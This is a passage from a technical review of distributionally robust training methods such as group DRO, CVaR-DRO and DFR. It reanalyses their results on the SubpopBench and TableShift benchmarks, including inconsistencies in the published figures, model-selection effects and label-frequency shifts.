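Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters for each algorithm on each dataset, then repeated the best one with three random seeds. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, dropout for BERT, and each method's own settings, such as group DRO's step size (from 0.001 to 0.1) and the fraction α in CVaR-DRO (from 1% to 100%).

The search did not include the L2 penalty, which had made a large difference to group DRO in the original experiments. This may be one reason group DRO reached only 78.6% on Waterbirds with group labels, compared with the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. It scored 89.0% on CelebA and 76.0% on MultiNLI, close to the original results.

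Yang and colleagues base their main results on the setting with no group labels in training or validation, which they consider the hardest and most realistic. As on CivilComments, group DRO then uses the classes as its groups and model selection uses worst-class accuracy, although the final test still measures worst-group accuracy. The main results exclude IRM, CORAL and a related method, MMD, because they need group labels, which leaves 17 algorithms.

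### Results without group labels

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is the last-layer retraining method from the earlier experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA. When group labels are unavailable, it refits the last layer on validation data with balanced classes.

| Dataset | Standard | Group DRO | CVaR-DRO | Class resampling | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite* | 50.1 | 59.2 | 50.2 | 55.0 | 60.8 |
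| MIMICNotes* | 80.4 | 83.7 | 65.6 | 82.6 | 80.2 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 74.7 | 50.2 | 74.3 | 75.8 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | 60.2 | 74.1 | 73.7 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 61.5 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 89.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 31.1 | 27.8 | 30.6 | 38.0 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.1 | 48.2 | 66.8 | 63.8 |
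| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 77.7 | 74.4 |
| Living17* | 27.7 | 31.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 | 26.3 |
| Average | 59.9 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 64.3 | 66.2 |

The table gives worst-group accuracies, in per cent, from the main comparison. Its rows are ordered from the least to the most balanced classes. Asterisks mark three datasets whose figures conflict with the detailed results.

Group DRO scored higher than standard training on seven datasets and lower on five, with an average gain of 4.6 points. CheXpert accounts for 33.0 points, or 60%, of the 55.0-point net gain across the twelve datasets. Without CheXpert, the average gain falls to 2.0 points.

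The CheXpert gain depends on an uncertain baseline. In a separate comparison of networks, Yang and colleagues report 59.2% on CheXpert for standard training of a ResNet, also pretrained on ImageNet, without group labels. With that baseline, group DRO's gain on CheXpert would be 15.5 points instead of 33.0, and its average gain over the twelve datasets would be 3.1 points.

The gains on CheXpert and CelebA are many times the variation between seeds. The losses on NICO++ (3.9 points) and MultiNLI (2.3 points) are each about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, so they could be due to chance. The 1.2-point loss on MIMIC-CXR is clearer, at almost four standard errors. On NICO++, several methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in all three runs. Neither score is possible in a group of 50 test photographs, the planned size, so some of the worst groups must be smaller, and a few photographs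 can change the result.

### Three rows that cannot show worst-group accuracy

Yang and colleagues also published detailed results for each dataset, and on CXRMultisite, MIMICNotes and Living17 these disagree with the main comparison.

| Dataset | Standard, main | Standard, detailed | Group DRO, main | Group DRO, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | 50.1 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 0.0 |
| MIMICNotes | 80.4 | 24.2 | 83.7 | 62.6 |
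| Living17 | 27.7 | 5.7 | 31.1 | 6.0 |

The detailed figures are more plausible. Worst-group accuracy can't exceed the average over groups, which is 50.2% for group DRO on CXRMultisite and 62.2% for standard training on MIMICNotes, so the main comparison's figures of 59.2% and 80.4% can't be worst-group accuracies. For Living17, the main comparison repeats the average accuracy. Yang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancies.

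With the detailed figures, standard training averages 49.2% over the twelve datasets, group DRO 55.7% and class resampling 56.4%. Group DRO's average gain over standard training grows to 6.5 points, but 92% of it now comes from CheXpert and MIMICNotes. On the other ten datasets, the average gain is less than a point.

Group DRO makes one of its largest gains on CXRMultisite but fails on the worst group. The standard model never predicts pneumonia, which makes it right 98.3% of the time. Group DRO raises the average accuracy over the two classes from 50.0% to 90.4%, but its worst-group accuracy is still 0.0%. A model that diagnosed pneumonia from the hospital alone would score almost exactly the same, because it would be right for the 90% of patients in each class who come from that class's usual hospital and wrong for everyone else. Group DRO therefore seems to have balanced the classes by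 relying on the hospital, a spurious attribute, which an objective defined over classes does not discourage.

### Why resampling did almost as well

Class resampling and group DRO over classes differ by only 0.2 points on average. On CheXpert, resampling gains 32.6 points and group DRO gains 33.0. The gap is wider on some datasets: resampling leads by 5.8 points on CelebA, and group DRO leads by 4.2 on CXRMultisite, where the results are unreliable. The small average difference implies that group DRO's adaptive weights add little, on average, to class balancing.

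The pattern across datasets supports this. In the main comparison, group DRO gained an average of 9.7 points on the six datasets with the least balanced classes and lost an average of 0.6 on the six with nearly balanced classes. ImageNetBG and Living17 further isolate the effect of the adaptive weights, because their classes are equally common, so reweighting gives exactly the same results as standard training. Group DRO's worst-class accuracy was 0.4 points lower than that of standard training on ImageNetBG and, in the detailed results, 0.3 points higher on Living17.

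Several other balancing methods average within a point of group DRO, including reweighting by class (63.6%), reweighting by the square roots of the class weights (64.2%) and balanced softmax, which corrects the model's outputs for class frequency (64.4%). The three methods that scored higher all train a network and then refit its last layer on balanced data. DFR reached 66.2%, and two versions of classifier retraining reached 66.1% and 65.4%.

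DFR's lead over group DRO comes mostly from Waterbirds, where it scored 15.9 points higher. Without Waterbirds, its average lead falls from 1.8 points to 0.5. The Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of each type of bird on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups, and DFR benefits from this without using group labels.

Yang and colleagues tested which stage of training benefits from balancing. They trained the features and the last layer separately, with or without balancing in each stage, and averaged the results across datasets with the same main type of shift.

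| Main type of shift | Balancing while learning features | Balancing while fitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The figures are changes in worst-group accuracy, in points, relative to standard training. For spurious correlations, they are consistent with the finding of Izmailov and colleagues that standard training already learns useful features. Yang and colleagues conclude from the second row that standard features are not good enough for every shift, but the evidence for this is weaker because the gain is only 1.1 points. No form of balancing helped with unseen attributes, as one would expect from group DRO's guarantee.

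### Why CVaR-DRO fell below standard training

CVaR-DRO averaged 57.8%, 2.1 points below standard training, even though it needs no group labels and seems suited to this setting. It did better than standard training on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and CheXpert, but scored 18.2 points lower on MultiNLI. Its worst-group accuracy on MIMICNotes is 0.0% in the detailed results, because the selected model never predicts that a patient will die.

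The objective itself suggests an explanation. Suppose a model can't tell the patients apart and gives everyone the same probability p of dying. About 10% die. If α is at most 10%, the worst fraction of examples consists entirely of whichever outcome has the higher loss, so CVaR-DRO minimises

max(−ln p, −ln(1 − p)),

which is lowest at p = 0.5. Standard training would choose p = 0.1, the true rate. A model that can partly separate the patients may still stay close to 50%, because every confident mistake adds a high loss to the worst fraction.

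The calibration results fit this account. The MIMICNotes model is right about 90.2% of patients, and its calibration error is 40.2%, as it would be if every predicted probability were close to 50%. On MultiNLI, which has three classes, accuracy is 75.4% and calibration error is 41.8%, which suggests an average confidence of about one third. The MIMICNotes model also gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor only 71.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for standard training.

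A better choice of α could have prevented some of this, since α = 1 is the same as standard training and was at the edge of the search range. With group labels in both sets, CVaR-DRO averaged 63.3%, compared with 62.0% for standard training.

### Results with group labels

Group DRO is meant for problems with known groups, and it does much better when it can use the group labels. The next table shows results with group labels in both training and validation, using the detailed figures for the three inconsistent datasets. In this setting, resampling and reweighting balance the groups instead of the classes.

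| Dataset | Standard | Group DRO | Difference | Group resampling | Group reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | 0.0 | 19.3 | +19.3 | 1.1 | 19.4 |
| MIMICNotes | 18.7 | 72.6 | +53.9 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| CheXpert | 50.2 | 74.5 | +24.3 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| CelebA | 62.6 | 89.0 | +26.4 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 | 70.6 | +6.9 | 73.3 | 72.5 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 78.6 | +9.5 | 77.7 | 86.9 |
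| MIMIC-CXR | 68.9 | 74.4 | +5.5 | 71.9 | 71.6 |
| NICO++ | 37.6 | 37.8 | +0.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 | 85.6 | +3.0 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 | 76.0 | +9.2 | 72.3 | 68.8 |
| ImageNetBG | 81.0 | 78.2 | −2.8 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Living17 | 8.7 | 9.7 | +1.0 | 10.3 | 8.7 |

Group DRO beat standard training on eleven of the twelve datasets, though by a point or less on NICO++ and Living17. Yang and colleagues published averages of 62.0% for standard training, 69.6% for group DRO, 69.8% for resampling and 70.8% for reweighting. The detailed figures instead put group DRO first at 63.9%, followed by reweighting at 63.5% and resampling at 62.0%. Group DRO has no clear lead over fixed balancing in either set of figures.

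MIMIC-CXR and MultiNLI provide the best evidence that group DRO's adaptive weights help. Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy on both, beating resampling by 2.5 points on MIMIC-CXR and 3.7 points on MultiNLI. These leads are several times the variation between seeds. Both datasets have nearly balanced classes and unbalanced attributes, and group DRO did worse than standard training on both when it used the classes as groups. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that current methods help little under attribute imbalance therefore applies less well to group DRO with group labels.

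On CXRMultisite, the group labels at least discouraged the method from relying on the hospital. Its worst-group accuracy rose to 19.3%, but with a standard deviation of 13.7 points, and its average accuracy fell by 14 points.

As on CivilComments, these scores are optimistic because Yang and colleagues picked the models on the test set. On ImageNetBG, which has no group labels for any method to use, this raised the score of standard training from 76.8% to 81.0%. Picking on the test set favours methods whose results vary most between attempts, so small differences in this table mean little.

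When only the validation set had group labels, the averages in the main comparison were 60.5% for standard training, 65.6% for group DRO, 59.9% for CVaR-DRO and 67.2% for DFR.

### Choosing when to stop without group labels

Most methods for subpopulation shift rely on group labels in the validation set, even those that need none in training. Yang and colleagues looked for a substitute. They recorded validation results throughout each training run and found where each of several rules would have stopped. They then compared the worst-group test accuracy at each stopping point with that of an oracle, which stops where this accuracy is highest.

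| Quantity used to choose the stopping point | Loss, six datasets | Loss, all twelve | Loss, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 2.7 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Best ranking of examples (AUROC) | 8.4 | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 10.2 | 30.9 |

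Selecting models by worst-class accuracy worked better than any other selection rule on ten of the twelve datasets. The reason is easiest to see on CheXpert, where about 90% of patients are ill. A model can reach 90% overall accuracy there by calling everyone ill, so selecting by overall accuracy tends to favor models that misclassify most healthy patients. Selecting by worst-class accuracy rejects those models. Each group is defined by a label and an attribute and so falls within one class, which means that a model that does badly on a class must also do badly on at least one group within it.

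The rule sometimes fails because a model can do well on a class overall but poorly on a group within it. On CelebA, for example, a model can classify most blond people correctly while failing on blond men. The experiment also tests the rule only for choosing when to stop training, but a practitioner must choose hyperparameters too. When Yang and colleagues used worst-class accuracy to choose both, group DRO's score fell from 78.5% to 68.3% on CelebA, by 5.2 points on MultiNLI and by 8.0 points on CivilComments.

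The SubpopBench paper reports that scores fell by less than 2 points on average across all methods without group labels in validation. For group DRO, the published average fell by 1.1 points, but that figure includes a supposed 10-point rise on CXRMultisite, where the detailed results show 0.0% in both settings. On the nine datasets with consistent figures, group DRO lost 2.6 points and standard training lost 0.9.

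Researchers still use group labels in validation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* chooses hyperparameters and stopping points by worst-group validation accuracy, and Wang and colleagues also assume that the validation set has group labels. According to the SubpopBench results, worst-class accuracy is the better fallback when these labels are missing, but it does not replace them.

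### Higher worst-group accuracy, lower precision

Accuracy within a group such as "healthy Black women" measures the share of its members the model identifies correctly. Precision instead measures how often the model is right when it calls someone healthy. Yang and colleagues define worst-case precision as the lowest precision for any class. Across the trained models on representative datasets, they found that worst-case precision falls as worst-group accuracy rises.

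CheXpert makes the cost concrete. The average accuracies imply roughly the following results for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are healthy.

| Model | Healthy patients called healthy | Ill patients called healthy | Precision for "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47 | 60 | 42% |
| Group DRO over classes | 79 | 190 | 29% |

The counts are approximate, and the precision figures are as published. Group DRO correctly clears many more healthy patients than standard training does, but it also wrongly clears about three times as many ill ones. Yang and colleagues call this trade-off alarming for medical diagnosis. Group DRO ranks patients about as well as standard training does (AUROC 86.2% versus 85.4%), so it seems mainly to have moved the threshold for calling a patient healthy, much as it did for toxic comments in CivilComments.

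Yang and colleagues consider the trade-off fundamental, but their results include exceptions. On Waterbirds with group labels, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 78.6% and worst-case precision from 60.7% to 70.9%. AUROC also rose, from 91.0% to 95.5%, which suggests that the model separated the classes better. Better separation can reduce both kinds of error, while moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

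Worst-group accuracy rises with adjusted accuracy, the average over equally weighted groups. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) also finds this relation in experiments that vary the make-up of the training data and keep the test set balanced. Higher adjusted accuracy there also goes with a smaller gap between the best and worst groups. The paper uses adjusted accuracy as its main measure, partly because an average changes smoothly with the model and is easier to analyse than a minimum.

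### Pretraining and later extensions

Yang and colleagues also varied the network and its pretraining, though only for standard training, DFR and one other method. The source of the pretraining data made the largest difference. Without group labels, standard training on Waterbirds reached 49.4% with a vision transformer pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet images and 82.7% with the same network type pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. The second score is higher than the 78.6% that group DRO reached with group labels and a ResNet-50. On CheXpert, the larger dataset raised standard training only from 40.4% to 52.5%, perhaps because Instagram contains few chest X-rays. Group DRO, which this experiment did not include, might also have improved with better pretraining.

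*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) adds a stronger competitor to the suite, an ensemble of varied classifiers. It compares methods without group labels on nine of the twelve datasets, leaving out MIMIC-CXR, MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite. Its scores and error margins for standard training match those of Yang and colleagues on eight of the nine, so they probably come from the same runs. On the ninth, Living17, it reports 48.0%, compared with their 27.7%. Its baselines include DFR and classifier retraining but not group DRO, so it does not retest the original comparison.

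## TableShift, fifteen prediction tasks on tabular data

The benchmarks covered so far are mostly images and text. Banks, hospitals and government agencies more often make predictions from tables, where each row is a person or an institution and each column holds a fact such as age, income or a test result. On tabular data, neural networks have no clear lead over older methods built from decision trees. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods, including several forms of DRO, on fifteen tabular tasks.

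No form of DRO consistently beat standard training. On the nine tasks where group DRO used domains as its groups, its average accuracy in the test domain was 79.1%. The same network scored 79.5% with standard training, and CatBoost, a tree method, scored 81.8%. Because CatBoost is also a different kind of model, only the comparison with the same network shows the effect of the training objective.

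### Fifteen tasks and their shift gaps

| Task | What the model predicts | Test domain | Positive labels, training to test | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments* | Pupil's next answer is correct | Ten new schools | 69.5% to 43.7% | 34.5 |
| HELOC | Borrower falls 90 days behind | Applicants with low credit ratings | 25.5% to 56.9% | 22.6 |
| Public Health Insurance | Person has public insurance | People with disabilities | 22.4% to 63.6% | 14.5 |
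| College Scorecard* | Few students complete degrees | Other types of college | 12.7% to 31.1% | 11.2 |
| ICU Mortality* | Patient dies in hospital | Medicare and Medicaid patients | 8.5% to 12.4% | 6.3 |
| Sepsis | Sepsis begins within six hours | Patients over 47 hours into their stay | 1.2% to 7.5% | 6.1 |
| Readmission* | Diabetic patient returns to hospital | Emergency-room admissions | 41.6% to 49.4% | 5.9 |
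| Childhood Lead | Child has high blood lead | Poor households | 2.9% to 8.0% | 5.1 |
| Diabetes* | Person has diabetes | Everyone except non-Hispanic whites | 12.7% to 17.4% | 4.5 |
| Hypertension | Person has high blood pressure | Overweight or obese people | 40.2% to 58.4% | 4.4 |
| ICU Length of Stay* | Stay exceeds three days | Medicare patients | 39.8% to 45.6% | 3.4 |
| Voting* | Person votes for president | Southern states | 80.4% to 75.4% | 2.6 |
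| Food Stamps* | Household receives food stamps | One southern region | 19.1% to 22.0% | 2.4 |
| Unemployment* | Person is unemployed | People without a high-school education | 3.4% to 5.2% | 1.3 |
| Income* | Income is at least $56,000 | New England | 32.1% to 39.8% | 1.3 |

The last column gives the shift gap of a tuned tree model in percentage points of accuracy, from 34.5 on ASSISTments to 1.25 on Income. Asterisks mark the ten tasks that Gardner and colleagues list as having several training domains. Training sets range from 2,220 rows for HELOC to four million for Public Health Insurance.

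As in WILDS, the selection rules favour large gaps. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which tuned trees did significantly worse in the test domain. Where several splits were plausible, they tried each candidate domain as the test set and looked for the largest gap. For example, sepsis showed no gap when they split the data by hospital, so they split it by length of stay instead. If anything, this makes the tasks unusually hard for trees.

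Gardner and colleagues ran 100 trials of an adaptive hyperparameter search for each method on each task, and kept the trial with the highest validation accuracy on the training domains. No method could use data from the test domain, even without labels. The DRO methods had more settings to tune within the same 100 trials. The search also allowed strong weight decay, a form of the L2 penalty that the SubpopBench search had left out, so weak regularisation is less likely to explain a poor result for group DRO here.

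The selection rule is a bigger problem, because choosing models by average accuracy can cancel out the effect of group DRO.

### Which robust methods took part

Gardner and colleagues used each of the DRO methods to train a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. They also trained the same kind of network in the standard way as a baseline.

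Chi-squared DRO and CVaR-DRO share a single label-free entry in the results, which covers all fifteen tasks. The hyperparameter search chose between them on each task, so the results do not show which did better.

Group DRO over domains needs at least two training domains, so it applies to only ten of the fifteen tasks. Gardner and colleagues ran it on nine of these, omitting ASSISTments because its roughly 700 training schools made the method impractical. Group DRO over labels treats the positive and negative examples as two groups, so it can run on every task. Adversarial label DRO, a related method, looks for the worst weighting of the two classes within a limited distance, but it was too slow for the two largest datasets.

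The tree methods are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which all use gradient boosting. A decision tree sorts rows by a sequence of questions about their columns, such as whether a patient is over 60. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors.

### Results on the same nine tasks

Gardner and colleagues published average accuracies for the tasks with several training domains, but the averages do not all cover the same tasks. The averages for group DRO over domains and adversarial label DRO leave out ASSISTments, where every method that ran lost at least 33.9 points. The next table adds two averages calculated from the published results for each task, one over the nine tasks on which all the listed methods ran and one over all fifteen where possible.

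| Method | Published, training domains | Published, test domain | Nine tasks, training domains | Nine tasks, test domain | Fifteen tasks, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, standard | 84.5 | 77.4 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 75.5 |
| Chi-squared or CVaR-DRO | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.3 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Group DRO over domains | 83.2 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 79.1 | – |
| Group DRO over labels | 82.9 | 75.9 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 72.2 |
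| Adversarial label DRO | 83.4 | 79.2 | 83.4 | 79.2 | – |
| XGBoost | 85.7 | 78.3 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| LightGBM | 85.6 | 78.1 | 84.7 | 80.3 | 75.7 |
| CatBoost | 86.2 | 79.4 | 85.3 | 81.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO over domains beats the plain network by 1.7 points in the published test-domain averages, but trails it by 0.4 points when the two are compared on the same nine tasks. It is ahead only on Food Stamps, by 0.2 points, tied on three tasks and behind on five. Its largest deficits are on College Scorecard (1.6 points) and Readmission (1.2 points).

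Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the whole search for the plain network with new random seeds, its test-domain accuracy changed by up to 1.4 points on College Scorecard and 1.5 on Hypertension. They did not repeat the search for any DRO method in its main form. The results are therefore stronger evidence that group DRO ties with the plain network than that it does worse.

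The missing task also affects one of the main findings. Gardner and colleagues concluded that robust methods tend to narrow the shift gap by lowering accuracy in the training domains, without raising it in the test domain. In the published averages, the gap is 7.1 points for the plain network and 4.1 for group DRO over domains. Without ASSISTments, the plain network's gap is 4.0, so group DRO did not narrow it. The six domain-generalisation methods, including CORAL and IRM, had wider gaps than the plain network on these nine tasks, from 4.6 to 6.6 points.

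The finding does fit group DRO over labels. Its gap on the nine tasks was 3.8 points, slightly narrower than the plain network's. But its accuracy was 1.7 points lower in the training domains and 1.6 points lower in the test domain, so the narrower gap doesn't help anyone who relies on the predictions.

### Where DRO came first, and where it always answered no

A DRO method took first place alone on only one task, Income, while CatBoost did so on six. On Income, adversarial label DRO scored 81.9% in New England, compared with 81.4% for CatBoost and 81.3% for the plain network, but the confidence intervals overlap or touch.

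The label-free entry beat the plain network on five tasks, tied on five and lost on five. Its clearest gain was on Public Health Insurance, where it scored 64.7%, compared with 61.2% for the plain network and 69.0% for CatBoost. That task has more than 800,000 test rows, so sampling error is negligible, but a different search might have produced another result.

Its 1.7-point deficit over the fifteen tasks comes entirely from HELOC and Hypertension. It scored 43.1% on HELOC, exactly the share of borrowers in the test domain who did not fall behind on payments, and 41.6% on Hypertension, exactly the share of people without high blood pressure. Its in-distribution scores also match the shares of negative labels, so both models seem to have predicted the negative label for everyone. On the other thirteen tasks, it was 0.2 points ahead of the plain network.

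The selection rule may have caused the failure on HELOC. In the training domain, always answering "no" was right for 74.5% of people and the plain network for 73.4%. In the test domain, the plain network was right for 53.8%, almost eleven points more than always answering "no". The validation set had only 278 people, so one percentage point was about three people.

Other tasks are little help in judging any objective. On Childhood Lead, all twelve methods that ran scored 92.0%, which is the share of children without high lead levels. On Sepsis, all the DRO methods that ran matched the score for always answering "no". Averages that include such tasks make the methods look more similar than they might on a measure that weights both classes equally.

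### Separating the objective from the model

On the nine shared tasks, CatBoost was 2.6 points more accurate in the test domain than group DRO over domains. Most of this difference comes from the change of model rather than from DRO. With standard training, the network used for group DRO was 0.4 points more accurate than with group DRO, and CatBoost was 2.2 points more accurate than the network with standard training.

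A single task also accounts for much of the difference between models. On ICU Length of Stay, which has over 1,000 columns, CatBoost scored 67.4%, while the plain network and group DRO both scored 54.4%, the same as always answering "no". Without this task, CatBoost's lead over the plain network falls from 2.2 points to 0.9. Two other tree methods, XGBoost and LightGBM, were only about 0.3 points ahead of the network over all fifteen tasks.

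Group DRO might perform better with a stronger network. Its usual algorithm relies on gradient descent, and Gardner and colleagues note that it cannot easily be combined with boosted trees, which are not smooth functions. They therefore combined it with three stronger networks: FT-Transformer, which turns each column into a token and applies attention; NODE, which imitates an ensemble of trees; and a ResNet for tables. They tuned each network with standard training and with group DRO on five tasks. The next table omits Childhood Lead, where every combination scored 92.0%.

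| Task | FT-Transformer, standard | FT-Transformer, group DRO | NODE, standard | NODE, group DRO | ResNet, standard | ResNet, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College Scorecard | 85.9 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 85.4 | 82.4 |
| Food Stamps | 81.6 | 79.5 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| Voting | 85.5 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 86.0 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| Hypertension | 60.4 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 59.0 |

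These are accuracies in the test domain. Group DRO did better with all three networks on Voting, but by no more than 1.1 points, and the test set is small enough that the confidence intervals overlap. It did worse with all three on College Scorecard, by up to 4.4 points. Its average accuracy over College Scorecard, Food Stamps and Voting was 0.9 points lower.

The Hypertension result is hard to interpret because Gardner and colleagues list the task as having only one training domain and do not explain what served as groups. With a single group, group DRO and standard training have the same objective, so any difference between them would come from the search or from chance.

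Gardner and colleagues suggest that group DRO may help weak networks but not strong ones, which would explain why it appeared to improve the plain network in the main results. But that improvement disappears on the nine shared tasks, so there is no evidence here that it helps either kind.

### Average accuracy is a poor test of group DRO

TableShift scores a model by its average accuracy over the whole test domain, and Gardner and colleagues do not report accuracy for each training domain. Group DRO may therefore have improved accuracy in the worst training region or hospital without this appearing in the scores. Group DRO's guarantee does not cover the test domain, just as it does not cover the new cameras and hospitals in WILDS.

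Results can be very different when a test scores the worst group. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* includes an experiment on Adult, a set of US census records, with groups defined by race and income. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with standard training and 56% with group DRO, even though the mix of education levels differed between training and testing. All the groups appeared in the training data, which is the situation group DRO was designed for. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022) includes tests of this kind on boosted trees.

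TableShift therefore tests only whether training for the worst known domain improves average accuracy in a new domain, and on these tasks it did not.

### The link between shift gaps and label frequencies

The four tasks with the largest shift gaps also have the largest changes in label frequency. Gardner and colleagues measured this change as the squared difference between the shares of positive labels in the two domains. Across tasks and models, the correlation between this measure and the size of the shift gap was about 0.7. They found no clear relationship between the gap and their measures of change in the inputs or in the link between inputs and labels, although they describe all these measures as approximate.

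Simple arithmetic explains part of the link. Suppose a model is right on a share a₁ of positive examples and a₀ of negative ones. If a share q of the examples is positive, its accuracy is

q a₁ + (1 − q) a₀.

When the share of positives changes to q′ and nothing else changes, accuracy changes by

(q′ − q)(a₁ − a₀).

On HELOC, a model that always answers "no" gets every positive wrong and every negative right (a₁ = 0, a₀ = 1). The share of positives rises by 31.4 points, so the model's accuracy falls by the same amount, from 74.5% to 43.1%. On Public Health Insurance, the plain network's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 61.2%. The change in label frequencies alone could produce that fall if the network were right for about 44% of people with public insurance and 91% of those without it. This explanation is only a possibility, because Gardner and colleagues do not publish the network's accuracy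 on each class.

On ASSISTments, the change in the share of correct answers can explain only a small part of the fall in accuracy. The plain network was right 93.3% of the time in the training schools, where 69.5% of answers were correct. Even if all its errors were on incorrect answers, it would still have been right on 78% of them, so a₁ − a₀, its accuracy on correct answers minus its accuracy on incorrect ones, could be at most 0.22. The share of correct answers was 25.8 points lower in the new schools, which could lower accuracy by at most 6 points, but accuracy fell by 35. Most of the fall must come from pupils or questions in the new schools that differ from those in the training schools even when the label is the same.

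In theory, group DRO over labels protects against changes in label frequency. If a model is equally accurate on both classes, a₁ − a₀ is zero and the formula gives no loss in accuracy. But this holds only if the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. ASSISTments badly violates this condition, and group DRO over labels lost 35.4 points there.

Model selection may have caused another problem on Public Health Insurance. Group DRO over labels scored 77.6% in the training domain and 36.4% in the test domain, which again matches always answering "no". A model that does this gets every positive example wrong, which is strange for a method that should protect the worse class. If one trial had produced a model that was right for 75% of each class, it would have scored 75% in both domains, provided nothing changed within the classes. The selection rule would have rejected that model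 because always answering "no" scored 77.6% in the training domain.

Group DRO over labels can lower accuracy even when it does balance the classes. On Unemployment, it scored 92.6% in the test domain, compared with 96.0% for standard training and 94.8% for always answering "no". The share of positive labels rose only from 3.4% to 5.2%, and the method seems to have lost accuracy because it was trained for a much larger change.

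### Correcting for label frequencies at test time

A training method has to guard against many possible label frequencies. A method that sees the test inputs can try to estimate the actual ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *AdapTable*, do this without any labels from the test domain and without retraining the model. The basic correction multiplies the predicted probability of each class by

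estimated test frequency / training frequency,

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a HELOC model gives a borrower a 40% chance of falling behind. If the estimated test frequencies were exactly right, the correction would multiply that probability by 56.9/25.5 and the probability of staying on schedule by 43.1/74.5. After rescaling, the chance of falling behind would be 72%, and the prediction would change from "no" to "yes".

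The full method also recalibrates the model's confidence and averages the corrected and uncorrected probabilities. On HELOC, it raised a plain network's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the two classes) from 53.2% to 65.8%. Always giving the same answer would score 50%. On Childhood Lead, CatBoost scored exactly 50.0%, which confirms that its high ordinary accuracy came from a constant answer. The correction raised its balanced accuracy to 62.8%. On Voting, where label frequencies barely change, the correction lowered CatBoost's balanced accuracy from 80.4% to 79.6%.

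These results suggest that models could recover some of the loss on tasks such as HELOC if they had information that is unavailable under TableShift's rules. The results are not directly comparable with the DRO scores because Kim and colleagues used a different metric and did not test DRO.

### TabPFN v2 and other foundation models

Since 2023, much of the new work on TableShift has concerned tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. For a new task, the network takes the labelled training rows and a new row as input and predicts the new row's label, usually without updating its parameters. TabPFN v2 is one of the best known of these models.

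*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on College Scorecard, Readmission and Diabetes, along with six settings from WhyShift, another benchmark of tabular shifts. It ranked seven methods by accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones.

| Method | Average rank under shift |
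|---|---|
| CatBoost | 2.00 |
| XGBoost | 2.25 |
| TabPFN v2 | 4.25 |
| RealMLP | 4.25 |
| ModernNCA | 4.25 |
| Random forest | 5.00 |
| Plain network | 6.00 |

RealMLP and ModernNCA are newer neural methods for tables. The boosted trees ranked clearly higher, but the ranks combine all nine settings, only three of which come from TableShift. The test also put TabPFN v2 at a disadvantage. It was designed for up to 10,000 training rows, and the TableShift tasks had between 19,146 and 43,908 even after Cheng and colleagues cut each dataset to 50,000 rows in total.

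Their results on unshifted data show again how accuracy can mislead. On Diabetes, TabPFN v2 had an accuracy of 87.5%, slightly above CatBoost's 87.4%. Its balanced accuracy was 51.0%, so it identified almost none of the people with diabetes. CatBoost's balanced accuracy was only a little better, at 55.7%.

In July 2026, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues released a larger comparison, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*. They ran nine such models, including four versions of TabPFN, on HELOC, Voting and Childhood Lead without tuning. They report that all nine did worse under shift, with ROC-AUC gaps of 0.003 to 0.060. Models that did better in the training domain also tended to do better in the test domain, as Gardner and colleagues had found for older methods.

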